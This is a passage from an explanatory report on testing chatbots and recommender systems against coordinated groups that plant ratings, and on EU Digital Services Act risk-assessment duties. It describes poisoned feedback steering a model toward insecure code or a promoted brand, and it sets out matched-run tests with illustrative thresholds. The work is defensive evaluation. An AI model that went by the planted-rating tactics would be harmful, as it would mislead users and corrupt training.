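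Developers should also screen for prompts that dictate the answer, like the attackers' questions in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues. They could rewrite each rated question neutrally and have the model answer the new version several times. If the rated claim appears only with the original wording, the thumbs-up is weak evidence of how the model should answer other people, and developers can leave that rating out of training.

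This screen would also catch innocent requests, such as one for a story about an invented animal. Leaving out the rating doesn't harm the user who made the request, so the developer can tolerate some mistakes. The screen wouldn't stop a group from promoting something the model already produces on its own, such as the insecure code in the same experiments.

The most direct way to check the suspect ratings' effect is to train the model twice, once with them and once without, and keep everything else the same. The developer then asks both versions neutral questions about the topic. Suppose the version trained on all ratings recommends one brand of reed wax in 30% of 400 answers, and the version trained without the suspect ratings recommends it in 10%. Training runs differ by chance, so the developer also needs to repeat the comparison several times, removing the same number of randomly chosen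 ratings instead of the suspect ones. If the two versions never differ by more than 3 points in these comparisons, the suspect ratings probably caused most of the 20-point gap.

Training a large model repeatedly is expensive. A developer that uses a reward model can start by training only the reward model twice and comparing the scores it gives to answers with and without the brand name. A small difference in those scores doesn't guarantee a small difference in the chatbot, but a large one is a good reason to run the full comparison. General ability tests can't replace these comparisons, because their scores hardly changed in the experiments where planted ratings worked.

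### A test with matched runs

To find out how large a group its system can withstand, an operator should test a copy of the system. Selvam and colleagues took this approach using X's code and data, and De Toni and colleagues used records from Kuaishou. Neither study changed what anyone saw on a live service.

The operator first writes down the group's aim, knowledge and permitted actions, and the largest effect the operator will tolerate. It then does two matched runs, one with the group and one without, as Li and colleagues did. The audience should be fresh accounts that took no part in training. Some should have no history and others a few interactions, because people may be easiest to reach just after they reveal an interest. The main results are the exposure lift and the share of fresh accounts that receive the target.

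Chance differences can look like small effects. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, each run needs about 3,800 fresh accounts to reliably detect an increase from 2% to 3% of them. Adding accounts doesn't show how much the trained model varies between runs, so the operator should also repeat each pair of runs about ten times with different starting points. A few pairs with no group in either run show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

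The operator should enlarge the group in steps, for instance from 10 accounts to 30, 100 and 300, while keeping the number of actions per account the same. At each size, the operator should test a group that acts naively and one that knows as much as a determined outsider could learn. In the playlist experiment, 200 playlists had a large effect with that knowledge and no effect without it.

The operator should set the stopping rule before the first run. One reasonable rule is to stop at the smallest group that exceeds the tolerated effect in at least nine of ten pairs, or at the largest group the operator considers plausible. The next table gives illustrative results for a service that tolerates an increase of 1 percentage point.

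| Accounts in the group | Increase in fresh accounts reached, no defence | The same with random sampling of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 10 | 0.1 points | 0.0 points |
| 30 | 0.6 points | 0.0 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points (stop) | 0.3 points |
| 300 | not run | 1.4 points (stop) |

The limit lies between 30 and 100 accounts without the defence and between 100 and 300 with it. The operator can multiply these numbers by the price of an account that lasts long enough to have an effect, and compare the result with what a seller or campaign might pay.

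Two further runs make the test fairer to honest users. In one, many unconnected people like the same new item within a short time, which shows how often the defence limits the effect of genuine likes. In the other, the group stops and the system retrains several times, which shows how long the group's effect lasts. Both runs depend on assumptions about how people react, which are the weakest part of any simulation.

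If the operator still needs to test the live service, it should use only accounts that its testers own and a harmless item that the system can't show to anyone else. The testers should stop immediately if an outsider receives the item. Yang and colleagues accepted that their tests on five websites might affect real users, but a platform with its own copy of the system can avoid that risk by testing on the copy.

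### The duty to assess manipulation in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires very large online platforms and search engines to carry out some risk assessment of this kind at least once a year and before they introduce functions that are likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

Article 34(2) requires the assessment to cover how "intentional manipulation of their service" affects the risks, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation". The wording, which Prighter's *Article 34* reproduces, doesn't mention small groups or set a number of accounts that a service must withstand. The word "including" seems to let it cover real volunteers as well as fake accounts. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* notes that the law's introductory recitals give coordinated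 manipulation and fake or bot accounts as examples. Platforms must keep the supporting documents for at least three years, so the records of a matched test could serve as evidence.

The European Commission's case against TikTok over the Romanian election relies on this duty and on Article 35, which covers measures to reduce the risks. The Commission can ask for access to algorithms in such a case, according to Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024). With that access, it could in principle require the kind of comparison outsiders can't make.

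Published assessments so far contain little evidence of this kind. The civil-society organisations Liberties and EPD criticise the first reports for lacking data on whether platforms' measures work. The European Board for Digital Services must also publish a yearly overview of risks and countermeasures. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) describes the Board's first report as largely a compilation of others' existing work.

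In a separate case about harmful content, the Commission's preliminary findings criticise TikTok's personalised feed for giving more weight to viewing time than to users' stated wish to see less of something. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* lists giving explicit preferences more weight and testing the algorithm regularly among the possible remedies. TikTok rejects the findings as inaccurate, Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports. If TikTok does give "Not Interested" reports more weight, the Kuaishou experiments suggest that each report should affect only the feed of the person who made it. Otherwise, the change could give coordinated groups more influence over other users' feeds.
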